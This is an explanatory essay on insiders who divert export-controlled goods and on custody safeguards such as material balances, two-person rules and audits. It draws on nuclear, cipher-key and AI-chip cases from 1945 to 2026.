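# Insider diversion of export-controlled goods, and the custody rules for staff with physical access

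## Who counts as an insider, and what custody rules are meant to do

Governments restrict the export of certain goods, software and technology, including uranium, missile parts, night-vision tubes and the processors used to train large AI models. Diversion means moving one of these items to a place, user or use that its licence or the law does not allow. An insider is someone whose job gives them authorised access to the item or to the records and checks that protect it, so they have less need than an outsider to use burglary or fraud. Custody rules specify who may hold an item, who records it, and who checks the record.

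Steven Rosine worked from 1996 to 2019 as a production engineer at Harris Corporation's night-vision plant in Roanoke, Virginia, where his job included handling the devices. Between 2012 and 2018 he stole image intensifier tubes, which amplify faint light, along with other components and whole night-vision systems. He sold them online and put more than $119,000 of the proceeds into a PayPal account, according to STL.News' *Steven Rosine Pleads Guilty to Selling Stolen Night Vision Goggle Components*, a reprint of the prosecutors' announcement. Most of the devices were third-generation tubes, which US law treats as arms for export purposes. Harris was their custodian, the party responsible for them when he stole them. His thefts broke the chain of custody, the continuous record of who held an item from maker to final user, while the devices were still at the factory.

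Rosine pleaded guilty to interstate transportation of stolen property, which is not an export offence, and prosecutors did not say which country the tubes ended up in. So the plea establishes a loss of custody but leaves open whether a diversion followed, as cases of this kind often do.

The effectiveness of a custody rule depends on who its designers assume might be dishonest. A rule that stops one engineer may do nothing against two people who cover for each other, and a firm that wants the goods diverted can bypass its own vetting and locks.

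### What an export control is

The US control list for dual-use goods, those with both civil and military uses, is the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first looks up the item on the list, then uses other parts of the regulations to determine whether it needs a licence, given its destination, buyer and purpose. An item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a licence. Goods subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99.

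Under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, the export rules cover everything inside the United States, US-origin items "wherever located", certain foreign products made directly from specified US technology or software, and foreign-made goods with enough controlled US content. That content must generally exceed 25 per cent of the item's value, or 10 per cent for destinations in two country groups under stricter treatment, though for some goods any amount is enough.

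Arms come under a separate system, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers using the US Munitions List. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy control some nuclear equipment and technology. The two main systems don't divide goods strictly into "dual-use" and "arms", since the Commerce Department also licenses some ammunition.

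An export licence ties goods to a destination and normally to an end user, the party that will finally use them. Moving the goods from one foreign country to another is a re-export and needs its own permission. EIN Presswire's *Arms Dealer Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Export American-Made Ammunition* reproduces the Justice Department's account of Manfred Gruber, sales director of a large Italian wholesaler of firearms and ammunition. Suppliers in Nebraska and Tennessee had licences to sell ammunition to that wholesaler on condition that it stayed in Italy. Gruber sent it to Kyrgyzstan without re-export permission, partly through a second Italian company, and most of it went on to Russia. In 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy over shipments worth more than $540,000. The American suppliers had licences for every delivery to Italy, and Gruber diverted the ammunition after it reached the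 licensed recipient, where he was a senior employee.

US law also binds foreign resellers, but the first seller's liability does not extend as far down the supply chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that AI chip designers and server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their products, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. Under BIS guidance on that standard, warning signs in a transaction create a duty to ask, and an exporter may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. Much therefore depends on what a sales clerk or shipping manager notices and whether they report it.

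### Access, authority and knowledge

The most developed account of the insider comes from nuclear security. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a non-binding guide that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised in 2020, defines an insider as an individual with authorised access to nuclear material, facilities, activities or sensitive information who could commit or facilitate a malicious act. Because the definition requires only that a person could do this, it covers every honest employee with such access. The IAEA uses "insider adversary" for an insider who knowingly commits or facilitates such an act.

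Insiders have at least one of three advantages over a burglar: access, authority and knowledge. Access may be physical or through a computer network. Authority is the power to carry out operations and direct other employees. Knowledge covers the site, its procedures, and how its alarms and accounts work. One of the three can be enough, as in the IAEA's example of a headquarters manager who seldom visits the facility but can issue a counterfeit delivery order. Insiders also include people who aren't on the payroll, such as vendors, contractors, first responders and the regulator's inspectors.

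These advantages let an insider choose when to steal, or spread a theft over years. They are not specific to uranium, and the same three words describe a freight forwarder's dispatcher or a data-centre technician reasonably well.

Insiders who help a diversion may be willing, coerced or deceived. A willing insider acts for money, ideology, revenge or ego, on his own initiative or because somebody recruited him. A coerced insider acts under blackmail or threat. The IAEA lists coercion as one of several motives, so it still counts a coerced employee as an adversary, but some of its remedies suit him in particular: help for staff in financial or medical trouble, and encouragement to report intimidation. A deceived insider ("unwitting" in the IAEA's guide) has no bad intent and does not know that someone is using him.

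Vetting does little to prevent deception, because a deceived employee would pass it honestly. Checking with someone outside the transaction does more. In STL.News' *North Carolina Man, David C. Bohmerwald, Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Export*, another reprinted announcement, a reseller bought 100 accelerometers, sensors that can be used in missiles, and told the American seller they were for a customer in Missouri. The seller found the request odd and called the authorities. Federal agents asked the Missouri company, which denied having any such order, and a BIS agent stopped the parcel on its way to China. Courthouse News' *Ex-Air Force reservist pleads guilty to exporting military gear to Russia* describes a group that bought dozens of thermal imaging devices from sellers across the United States by falsely promising not to export them, then shipped them to Russia.

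The roles below give insiders different advantages. Most of the checks adapt the IAEA's measures, and the compliance row also draws on Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audits of customer checks.

| Role | Main advantage | What the role can enable | Check that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Access; knowledge of alarms | Passage for people or goods; an alarm that nobody answers | Searches and camera review by people outside the guard team; rotation of partners |
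| Warehouse or freight worker | Access during packing and transit | Removal of goods, or extra goods leaving with a lawful shipment | Written approval before movement; seals that show tampering; a count on arrival |
| Inventory custodian | Authority over the records | A loss that never appears in the books | Separate staff for records and for handling; a stock count by another department |
| Auditor or inspector | Authority to certify; knowledge of weak points | A false clean result; a leak of what the inspection found | Escorts; changing teams; a repeat inspection by a second body |
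| Compliance officer | Authority to clear a customer or shipment | Approval in spite of warning signs | A second signature; an outside audit of customer checks |
| Manager | Authority over other staff | An improper order that subordinates take for a proper one | Approval from outside the chain of command; protected reporting; inspection by the state |

The inventory custodian is an awkward case because he keeps the stock records normally used to catch everyone else. Jian Zhao was a supply sergeant at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state. In the Department of Justice's *United States v. Jian Zhao* (2025), the grand jury quoted a performance report that made him responsible for the records and accountability of over $55 million of Army property. It alleged that he agreed to sell twenty government hard drives through a contact in China for $10,000. On 23 November 2026 he pleaded guilty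 to one conspiracy count, as JNS's *US Army sergeant pleads guilty in scheme to sell military info* reported. Prosecutors said that a former soldier had recruited him and that the scheme ran from about November 2021 to March 2025. The same performance report listed "monthly supply reports" among his areas of emphasis, but such reports are a poor check on the person who keeps the figures behind them.

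### The four tasks

The IAEA sorts its measures against insiders into preventive and protective ones. For controlled goods in general, these measures consist of four tasks: choosing people, limiting their access, keeping accounts, and having someone independent check them.

Screening staff means confirming their identity and work history, then checking for debts, grievances, dependencies and criminal records, as far as national law permits. The IAEA wants employers to repeat the assessment during employment, and more often for staff with more access. The Rosine case shows why, because prosecutors say his first thefts came around 2010, some fourteen years after Harris hired him, so even a perfect background check in 1996 would have found nothing. Zhao had been vetted and held a security clearance.

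Limiting access means dividing up areas, duties, working hours and information so that no single insider has enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a diversion. Staff without clearance enter under escort. The most sensitive work follows the two-person rule, under which nobody handles an item alone and each of the two can recognise a wrong act by the other. Insiders can defeat these measures by colluding with each other or with an outsider, combining the access, authority or knowledge that the rules divide. The IAEA recommends rotating pairs where possible, since long friendship makes people complacent. Rotation makes collusion harder but does not rule it out.

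Accounts record what material is held, how much there is, where it is, who moved it, and on whose authority. That authority should be given before the material is moved, under a written procedure that states who may take material out of a store, when, and with whose approval. Logs of who entered an area or opened a file are also part of the accounts, provided that the people listed in them cannot edit them.

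Someone then has to check the records against the stock. The IAEA asks for inspections, some unannounced, "by the operator or by independent teams". The "or" lets a company use its own audit team, which can be independent of the storekeeper but still depends on the company for its pay.

### Goods that are measured, counted or copied

What the accounts can show depends on the goods. Some materials come in bulk, as powder, liquid or metal, and a custodian can only measure them. Every measurement has an error, so a small shortfall may be theft or may be the scales. The standard tool is the material balance, a comparison of what should be in stock with what the instruments find. The IAEA warns of "protracted theft", repeated removals each too small for the system to register. Besides the tubes, Rosine stole about 66 pounds of indium, a soft metal used in making night-vision devices, between roughly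 2010 and 2014. Spread evenly over four years that is about five ounces a week. (Prosecutors described the devices as export-controlled, not the indium.)

Objects with serial numbers are easier to account for, at least in principle, because measurement error can't explain a missing item. Someone still has to check that each item on the shelf is the one listed in the register, since labels can be forged. Someone also has to count often enough to detect losses in time, and Rosine took countable objects for about six years.

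An insider can take information without anything going missing, by copying it. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a Californian defence contractor, copied more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to personal storage devices in the weeks before his employment ended in April 2023, more than 1,800 of them after he had accepted a job with a competitor. Some of the files were marked "EXPORT CONTROLLED". He pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets (BNO News, *U.S.-China citizen pleads guilty to stealing U.S. missile blueprints*, 2025). A stock count would have found every file in place. Only a record of the copying could show the loss, and by then the copy would already exist. For this reason, the IAEA's approach to computer systems relies more on prevention, and on detection and response, than on barriers that slow a thief down.

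Export law covers information as well as objects. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, pleaded guilty to charges that included exporting technical data related to defence articles without a licence (Legal Newsline, *U.S. Army analyst pleads guilty over espionage charges involving China*). He received seven years (News, *US Army sergeant pleads guilty to selling defense secrets to China*, 2026). Zhao's hard drives fall into both categories, since a count could have revealed that the drives were missing but not that their contents had been copied.

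### The dishonest employee and the dishonest custodian

In the IAEA's guide, all four tasks at a facility fall largely to the operator, which vets the staff, writes the security plan, keeps the records and may run the inspections. That makes sense if the operator is the victim, as Harris was when it lost its own tubes, because a victim wants to catch the thief.

If the custodian is itself diverting the goods, its internal controls protect the diversion, because the firm picks the people, grants the access and writes the accounts, and the internal auditor reports to whoever gave the order. Adding or tightening internal rules does not help much, since the people who would enforce them are involved in the diversion. The check has to come from a party that the custodian neither employs nor directs, which in practice means the state or someone acting for it.

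Many cases fall between the two. Gruber worked for the licensed wholesaler, but the Justice Department said that he and a co-conspirator also controlled the Italian companies through which the ammunition passed. The distinction is also less clear when the accused is senior. In 2026, three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, were indicted on charges of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. When a sales director or an executive diverts goods, the firm may be a victim, an accomplice, or partly both, and an outside official often can't tell which until a court has seen the internal messages.

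The state also knows less about a custodian than the custodian knows about its staff. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which show what a firm has shipped or received over time but not what is in its racks today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres with validated end user status, which BIS gives to foreign customers it has approved in advance to receive certain items, must keep such logs and report twice a year. BIS can trace a sample of shipments through invoices and waybills, but a firm can forge documents or hide behind shell companies, and Avellar and Grunewald expect this method alone to work only against actors of low to moderate sophistication. An end-use check, in which officials visit to see whether the goods are where the exporter said, gives more direct evidence, but BIS has enough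 staff to check only a fraction of exports.

A visit can also confirm everything a custodian has declared and still miss what the custodian left out. In nuclear safeguards, where the suspect is the state itself, the IAEA learned this in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald attribute its failure to detect the clandestine weapons programme of the late 1980s and early 1990s partly to its reliance on mechanistic inspections of facilities. It later began using a much broader range of information about each country.

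One proposal for chips is that BIS could accredit private auditors to share the work, though no accreditation system exists yet. These auditors would need their own rules because their authorised access and detailed knowledge of each site's weak points would make them insiders under the IAEA's definition.

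## Uranium and cipher keys, 1945 to 1990: accounting and the two-person rule

In the decades after 1945, the American government held secret stocks of enriched uranium and of lists of settings for military cipher machines. One employee could carry either out of a building, or copy the lists there. The government gave security clearances to the people who handled these materials, and when it checked on them later, it mostly assumed they were honest.

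The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) leased enriched uranium to private firms that made reactor fuel, and a firm that returned too little paid for the difference. *The NUMEC Affair*, Mattson's collection of declassified records, includes minutes of a February 1966 briefing at which AEC staff told their commissioners that this system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility". The staff conceded that it might not reveal a deliberate and systematic diversion.

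### The material balance

In a plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid, some of the metal always sticks to pipes and filters or leaves as waste. So at intervals the plant stops work and measures what it has. Whatever came in during the period must either have gone out or still be there, which gives the material balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

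The first three terms give the stock expected from the records, and the last is the measured stock. American regulators call the result the inventory difference, and older documents call it "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts the period with 400 kg, receives 600 kg, ships 570 kg (including measured waste) and measures 424 kg at the end. The expected stock is 430 kg, so 6 kg is missing.

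The 6 kg shortfall may be only measurement error, which can push the result somewhat above or below zero even when no material is missing. Suppose the standard error of the result, the typical size of its chance variation, is 5 kg and the errors follow a bell curve. The plant's managers want an alarm level that the result will exceed in only 5 per cent of periods when no material is missing. On a bell curve, 5 per cent of results lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the average, so they set the alarm at 1.645 × 5, or about 8.2 kg, which the 6 kg shortfall does not reach.

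If an employee removes 1.5 kg over the period, a little at a time, the average result rises from zero to 1.5 kg, and the alarm sounds only if chance errors add another 6.7 kg. Errors of at least that size, or 1.34 standard errors, occur about 9 per cent of the time. The alarm would sound 5 per cent of the time without any theft, so the theft raises the chance of an alarm by four percentage points.

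| Amount stolen in the period | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| 1.5 kg | 9% |
| 5 kg | 26% |
| 8.2 kg | 50% |
| 16.4 kg | 95% |

Lowering the alarm level does not help much. An alarm set at 1.5 kg would catch this theft half the time, but it would also sound in 38 per cent of periods with no theft, and staff soon learn to explain away an alarm that sounds so often. Better instruments would help, but to catch the theft 95 per cent of the time without more false alarms, the plant would need to cut its standard error to about 0.46 kg, one-eleventh of its present value.

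A thief who repeats this for twelve periods has 18 kg. An accountant who adds up the twelve balances is more likely to detect the loss, but how much more likely depends on where the errors come from. If each balance has its own independent error, the standard error of the total grows to 17.3 kg, the alarm level rises to 28.5 kg, and the chance of detection is 27 per cent. If nearly all the error comes from stocktaking, most of it cancels out of the total, because each closing stock is also the next opening stock. The standard error then stays near 5 kg, and the chance of detection is about 97 per cent. Even then, the alarm sounds after most of the uranium has left. If the thief also estimates the waste, he may be able to hide the loss in his estimates.

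A plant therefore also needs physical controls, such as locked stores, seals, searches, and radiation detectors at the exits. A search at the gate can find 50 grams in a pocket even if the loss would not show up in the annual balance. In 1992, a worker at Podolsk, near Moscow, took about 1.5 kg in small amounts. The Texas Observer (1981) described two further measures then spreading through American weapons plants. Automation kept employees away from the material altogether, and computerised measurement was meant to detect very small thefts as they happened. The first such measurement system began operating at Los Alamos in 1978.

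### The missing uranium at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel at Apollo, Pennsylvania, under its founder and president, the chemist Zalman Shapiro. Early in 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission's Oak Ridge office took a routine inventory of the highly enriched uranium it had leased to the plant, a material used in bombs and naval reactors, and found a large shortage. That November the commission sent accounting experts, who put the shortfall since the plant opened at 178 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Known processing losses explained about 84 kg, leaving 93.8 kg unexplained.

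The plant handled so much material that such a loss was easy to overlook. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, counted about 260 kg missing by the end of 1966, only 1.2 per cent of what the plant had received. A one per cent error on that amount comes to more than 200 kg.

Careless handling is the simplest explanation. Charles Keller, who led Oak Ridge's oversight of the plant's accounts, told the FBI in 1979 that NUMEC probably lost most of the material through sloppy operations, missing records and bad sampling. Some of it may still be nearby: Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago*, raised the possibility that it lies in the plant's old waste dump. What workers found when a later owner dismantled the plant gives this explanation some support. Out of a cumulative shortfall of 463 kg for 1957 to 1978, they had recovered 95 kg by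 1982, and measurements showed about 31 kg more in the walls and floors. That still left 337 kg. (These totals cover the plant's whole life, so they can't simply be subtracted from the 93.8 kg of 1965.)

The rival explanation is that somebody shipped uranium to Israel for its weapons programme. In April 1968 the director of the CIA, Richard Helms, asked the attorney general to investigate Shapiro's relations with the Israeli government. Glenn Seaborg, the former AEC chairman, noted in 1978 that two government inspectors had told him of enriched uranium picked up in Israel and identifiable as the product of a plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. He added that the United States had also sold such material to Israel officially, so the uranium might have come from those sales. Mattson answers that the official supply was 93 per cent enriched, whereas the CIA's sample was 97.7 per cent. He says that only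 Portsmouth made this grade, that it was used only in naval fuel, and that NUMEC processed it. If the 97.7 per cent figure is right, the sample is hard to explain innocently. But the CIA has not released the analysis, and the public knows the figure only at second hand.

A former employee also told the FBI in 1980 that one night in the spring of 1965 he had seen men loading canisters of the type used for highly enriched uranium onto a truck, with shipping papers for Israel. He came forward fifteen years after the event, when he had employment concerns with the plant's new owner.

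Shapiro denied any diversion, and the Justice Department never charged him. In 1977, President Carter's national security adviser told Carter that an intensive search had produced no proof. That search may not have been intensive, because President Ford's attorney general had told him in 1976 that the FBI "did not conduct an investigation" and that the department therefore could not claim there was no evidence of a crime. A secret 1978 review by the General Accounting Office did not settle the matter either. The government released it decades later, and the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) found that it only highlighted the mystery. No diversion has been proved, though Mattson, who has written a book arguing that one happened, calls the evidence "strong but not incontrovertible".

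A material balance shows how much material is unaccounted for, and the AEC had little other evidence. Keller said there was "absolutely no way to say how or where it went", and added that if he were planning to steal nuclear material, he would want exactly this kind of sloppy plant. Officials also disagreed about how many insiders a theft would have needed. Keller thought that removing even 50 kg would have taken a great deal of collusion, but staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's oversight of such plants, later concluded that it would have been relatively easy.

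The AEC had calculated the explained losses from NUMEC's own records. If NUMEC's managers had been shipping uranium abroad, those records would have concealed it. In 1966, the AEC's staff warned that a shipper working with a foreign government could send out more than its books showed.

### Two cans from Wilmington

Fourteen years after the Apollo inventory, another plant lost uranium and got it back in less than a week. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Circular No. 79-08, Attempted Extortion* (1979), a contractor's temporary employee worked the day shift at General Electric's fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, on Friday 26 January 1979. He returned that night and allegedly left about an hour later with two five-gallon cans of uranium oxide powder in his car. On Monday morning the general manager found a sample of powder at his office door, with a letter demanding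 $100,000. The writer threatened to send samples to newspapers and politicians, and then to scatter powder in a large city. The FBI arrested a suspect on 1 February and recovered all the material. NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. thwarts uranium plot* identified him as David Dale, 39, and reported that he was charged with trying to obtain $100,000 from General Electric.

The letter put the gross weight of the cans at about 145 pounds, or 66 kg. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's records also list 66 kg, enriched to 2.6 per cent, while NZPA-Reuter reported 68 kg. The powder was far too weakly enriched for a bomb. It held at most about 1.5 kg of uranium-235, an amount that the alarm in the worked example would miss nine times out of ten.

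General Electric could find this loss without a material balance because the cans had serial numbers and assigned places, and two of the places were empty. Hendry (1980), in *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident*, says the company's system had detected the missing cans and an internal inquiry had begun before management received the extortion letter. Hendry worked for General Electric, but The Texas Observer also reported that the discovery came hours before the demand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's circular confirms that the accounts identified the missing cans but does not say when.

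The accounts worked, but only after the cans had gone. Guards at the entrance had not looked closely at the man's identification. Contractors had removed a vehicle gate to install truck scales, and a normally locked door had failed to latch. The regulator observed that each fault would "seem insignificant if taken alone". Once inside, the man could reach the powder with nobody else present. The inspection found no breach of regulations, which suggests that the rules for low-enriched uranium at the time did not require enough to stop a single insider. The circular included no request for changes at other plants.

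### The Walker ring

The Navy's cipher offices had a harder problem, because a thief could copy secrets and leave the originals in place. A cipher machine protects messages only while the enemy lacks the key, the setting that sender and receiver share for a given day. The Navy distributed these settings as printed key lists. In October 1967 John Walker, a warrant officer on watch at the Atlantic submarine force's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, photocopied a secret document, put the copy in his pocket, and the next day walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington. The material he brought included the following month's settings for the KL-47 cipher machine, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). Some accounts say he began spying in 1968, but Walker and two of the KGB officers who handled him agreed on October 1967.

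In January 1968 Walker delivered a key list for a newer machine, the KW-7. Later that month North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 on board, and Soviet specialists hurried to the port. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) describes Walker as a crypto custodian, one of the people responsible for the keys, and estimates that he earned about $1 million.

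Before he had any thought of spying, he held a top secret cryptographic clearance, had excellent efficiency reports, and had passed the Navy's psychological screening for people with access to nuclear weapons. When his clearance later needed renewing, he forged the paperwork. In Norfolk, his status as an armed forces courier let him carry documents from headquarters to his quarters, where he photographed them.

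Walker later claimed that he had mostly sold expired key lists, which the Navy guarded much less closely. USNI News doubts that many people believe him. But expired keys are still valuable, because anyone who has recorded an enemy's radio traffic can use them to read it later. Smith (1997), a naval officer, thought in *Ultra and the Walker Case* that many of the messages were probably months old by the time the Soviets deciphered them, and that the worst damage came from what they learned about American weapons and tactics. A KGB defector said that Walker's material had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages. A key therefore needs guarding until it is destroyed, even long after it expires.

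Before retiring in 1976, Walker recruited a friend, the radioman Jerry Whitworth, who later held Walker's former post on the supply ship *Niagara Falls*. Walker also recruited his brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor, and in 1983 his son Michael, a clerk on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, who copied more than 1,500 documents.

A tip from Walker's former wife, Barbara, exposed the ring, rather than any inspection or stock count. She told the FBI about him in November 1984, but the agent who interviewed her noted that she had been drinking, judged her story not worth following up, and sent his report to be filed. A supervisor noticed it a month later during a routine check of inactive files. The FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, after he left 127 classified documents from the *Nimitz* at a roadside drop. Walker and Michael pleaded guilty; Walker received a life sentence and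 Michael 25 years. Arthur and Whitworth were convicted at trial; Arthur received three life terms and Whitworth 365 years.

In a 2001 thesis, Major Laura Heath asked why the Navy's communications security had been "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone" (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2009, *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*). Smith argues that the rules for handling keys and investigating staff were adequate on paper, but that people did not follow them. The forged clearance is consistent with that explanation. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which wrote the rules, had its own doubts. A declassified agency history, released through the National Archives, records that the NSA learned of a new KGB department set up to recruit foreign code clerks. A study under its head of communications security, David Boak, then concluded that keys were highly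 vulnerable to compromise, before the agency had heard of Walker. Both explanations are probably partly right, since full compliance would have made the forgery harder but would still have left a trusted man alone with a key list and a camera.

Smith also suggests that the leak lasted so long because the NSA was judging the security of a system it had built, which gave it a reason to look for other explanations first, and because replacing the Navy's cipher equipment worldwide would have been very expensive. Rich Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, saw from the early 1970s that the Soviets knew things they should not have known, but he had no proof of where they were getting the information.

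### What changed after 1985

The Navy's first measures were modest. The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported that the Navy would cut the number of people with access to classified material, have commanders evaluate their security officers in person, and begin random briefcase checks.

The Pentagon also appointed the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, made up of generals, officials and one corporate security director. *Keeping the Nation's Secrets*, its 1985 report, made 63 recommendations. It found that the Defense Department had once formally designated everyone with access to cipher material and had them sign a statement of their special responsibilities. The department dropped the scheme in 1975, while Walker was spying, because it covered hundreds of thousands of people and the paperwork seemed to bring little benefit.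 The commission wanted to bring back a narrower version, under which staff with continuing access to large quantities of key material, or to the most sensitive key material, would have to be US citizens and agree to take a polygraph test on request.

The commission considered the recruitment of someone already cleared a more probable threat than an agent getting through the first check. Yet the department was reinvestigating about 27,000 people a year, out of some 700,000 who were due for reinvestigation every five years. At that rate, one round would have taken 26 years. There was no uniform system of accountability for secret documents, and the commission asked for one. It also asked for a general rule that nobody work alone where top secret material was used or stored, though the heads of the military departments and defence agencies could set exceptions.

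The two-person rule for key material seems to have arrived quickly. In a comment on a post by Schneier (2005), a reader signing himself Boyd recalled that after Walker's arrest cryptographic material required two-person control, which became "a scheduling nightmare". He wrote that the Navy divided everyone into two groups, presumably so that neither group could open a safe alone. This is one man's unverified memory, but it fits the commission's proposal, and cipher offices now work this way.

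### How much a second person adds

Suppose 1 per cent of staff are corrupt and the duty roster pairs people at random. A person working alone has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt. If corrupt staff never approach their colleagues, the chance that both members of a pair are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, so the two-person rule cuts the risk a hundredfold.

But corrupt staff do approach colleagues, as Walker did. Exactly one member is corrupt in 1.98 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). If that person has a 20 per cent chance of recruiting the other, another 0.396 per cent of pairs become wholly corrupt, bringing the total to about 0.4 per cent. The second person then cuts the risk by a factor of about two and a half, compared with a hundred if no one is recruited.

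If p is the share of corrupt staff and r is the chance that a corrupt employee can recruit an honest partner, the general formula for the chance that a pair is compromised is p² + 2p(1 − p)r. When r is one half, this equals p, so a pair is no safer than one person alone. Above one half, a pair is less safe, because there are two people who might start the scheme. In the USNI News account, Walker tried to recruit his friend, his brother, his son and his daughter Laura, and succeeded with three of the four. Because he picked them, this rate is a poor guide to what a random colleague would do, but it gives some idea of how much friendship, family and debt can raise r.

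Rotation is meant to keep r low by separating pairs before they become close. It also limits what two people can do if they are already conspiring. If twenty people are paired at random, two conspirators share only one shift in nineteen on average, which seriously hinders a theft that depends on many small removals.

A drawback of rotation is that it introduces a recruiter to more colleagues. If each has a 20 per cent chance of accepting, he can expect about four refusals before somebody accepts. Each refusal leaves a witness, but that helps only if the witness reports him. Laura Walker was in the Army when her father approached her in 1979. She turned him down, but took five years to persuade her mother to go to the authorities. The Pentagon's commission found that the department had no formal channel for reporting a colleague except through the chain of command, and that only about 4 per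 cent of cleared contractors had ever passed on adverse information about their staff. It proposed telephone hotlines, drop boxes and cash rewards.

Separation of duties adds a third person with a different job. If two people remove an item from a store, the next count will reveal the theft unless a clerk in another office alters the register. Suppose the clerk has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, and the pair have a 20 per cent chance of recruiting an honest one. The chance that everyone needed for the theft will collude falls from 0.4 per cent with two people to about 0.08 per cent with three. This works for cans of uranium and for paper key lists that are physically removed. If someone photographs a key list, the list stays in the safe and the register stays correct, so the clerk has nothing to falsify. The protection then comes almost entirely from the second person in the room.

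All these figures also hold only if the people who draw up the roster are honest. A commander who wants to divert the material can choose both members of the pair and the clerk.

### The rules in force now

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current accounting rules, in Part 74 of its regulations, still define the inventory difference as opening stock plus additions, minus removals and closing stock. Licensees must also estimate its standard error. The requirements get stricter as the material gets closer to weapons-usable, and plants that hold the most dangerous quantities must also watch for sudden losses between stocktakes. Low-enriched powder like the powder that left Wilmington falls under the least strict requirements.

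Cipher offices apply the two-person rule, which they call two-person integrity, to top secret keys. The most sensitive key material also carries an accounting number that custodians track from production to destruction, so a missing item leaves a gap in the series. The Defense Department also audits the custodians. A recent version of its inspection checklist, copied at cyber.trackr.live, has separate items for managing the cipher account, training its custodian and training its users. It rates a failure in account management as low severity and a failure in either kind of training as medium.

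## Nuclear thefts after the Soviet collapse, and the international guidance on insiders

The Soviet Union kept its weapons material in closed cities and naval bases, and designed most of the defences there to stop an attack from outside. Staff at the better plants earned good wages, and some families had worked at the same plant for generations. After the state collapsed in 1991, prices rose faster than those wages almost every week. Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, an analysis from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, describes guards who went unpaid for months at a time. Some plants still recorded their material in handwritten ledgers.

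Ewell (1998), in *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995*, counted seven clear cases between 1992 and 1994 in which police recovered stolen uranium or plutonium that could be used in a weapon. For uranium, this means highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Only three of the cases had a confirmed source: the Luch institute in Podolsk, the naval base at Andreeva Guba and the Sevmorput shipyard.

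### Podolsk, 1992

Leonid Smirnov had worked for more than 25 years at Luch, which developed nuclear reactors for spacecraft. Between May and September 1992 he took home highly enriched uranium, 50 to 70 grams at a time, usually when his colleagues had left the room to smoke. He took about 1.5 kg in total, enriched to 90 per cent. In Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview whose title gets his first name wrong, he said he had hoped for $500 at most, about two years' salary, and wanted a new refrigerator and stove.

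Luch kept accounts, and Smirnov said it tracked every gram. But the plant accepted "irretrievable losses" of around 3 per cent in processing, and a careful worker lost less. If 100 kg passed through the laboratory and 1 kg was lost in processing, a worker could take another 2 kg without exceeding the allowance. Smirnov reckoned he could take about 1 per cent a month. Camp puts the whole theft at 1 per cent of the facility's material, which would make the 3 per cent allowance about 4.5 kg, three times what Smirnov took.

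An allowance of this kind is a worse check than the alarm in the earlier worked example. Managers in that example set the alarm according to measurement error, so a theft raised the chance of an alarm at least a little. Luch's allowance was so far above a careful worker's real losses that a small theft hardly raised the chance of an alarm. Smirnov also helped produce the figures by weighing and recording the uranium himself. PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* describes him as the foreman in charge of weighing and listing the uranium waste.

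Russian prosecutors later found the same weakness elsewhere. *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (Mytsykov 1995), an article by an aide to Russia's general prosecutor, gives the normal loss at Mayak, a much larger plant in the Urals, as between 0.08 and 0.85 per cent. That difference is 7.7 kg for every tonne processed, five times what Smirnov stole. In 1994, two years after Smirnov's thefts, prosecutors found that Luch still stored finished uranium in unmarked containers and measured it only at the end of the process.

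The gate was the other possible check. It had no radiation detectors, and Smirnov said that nobody searched bags. Even a poor search might have stopped him, because he had to pass the gate so often. Camp puts the number of removals at 25 to 30. If a search had caught him only one time in ten, his chance of getting through 25 times would have been 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7 per cent. A thief who can see when the guards are searching would do better. In a test at another weapons plant, sentries let through one in every two or three people carrying material out, which is a poor result but still a much higher detection rate than the one in ten assumed here.

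Camp thinks a two-person rule would probably have prevented the theft or helped to detect it. The rule would have had to cover smoking breaks, because Smirnov had colleagues in the laboratory and waited for them to leave.

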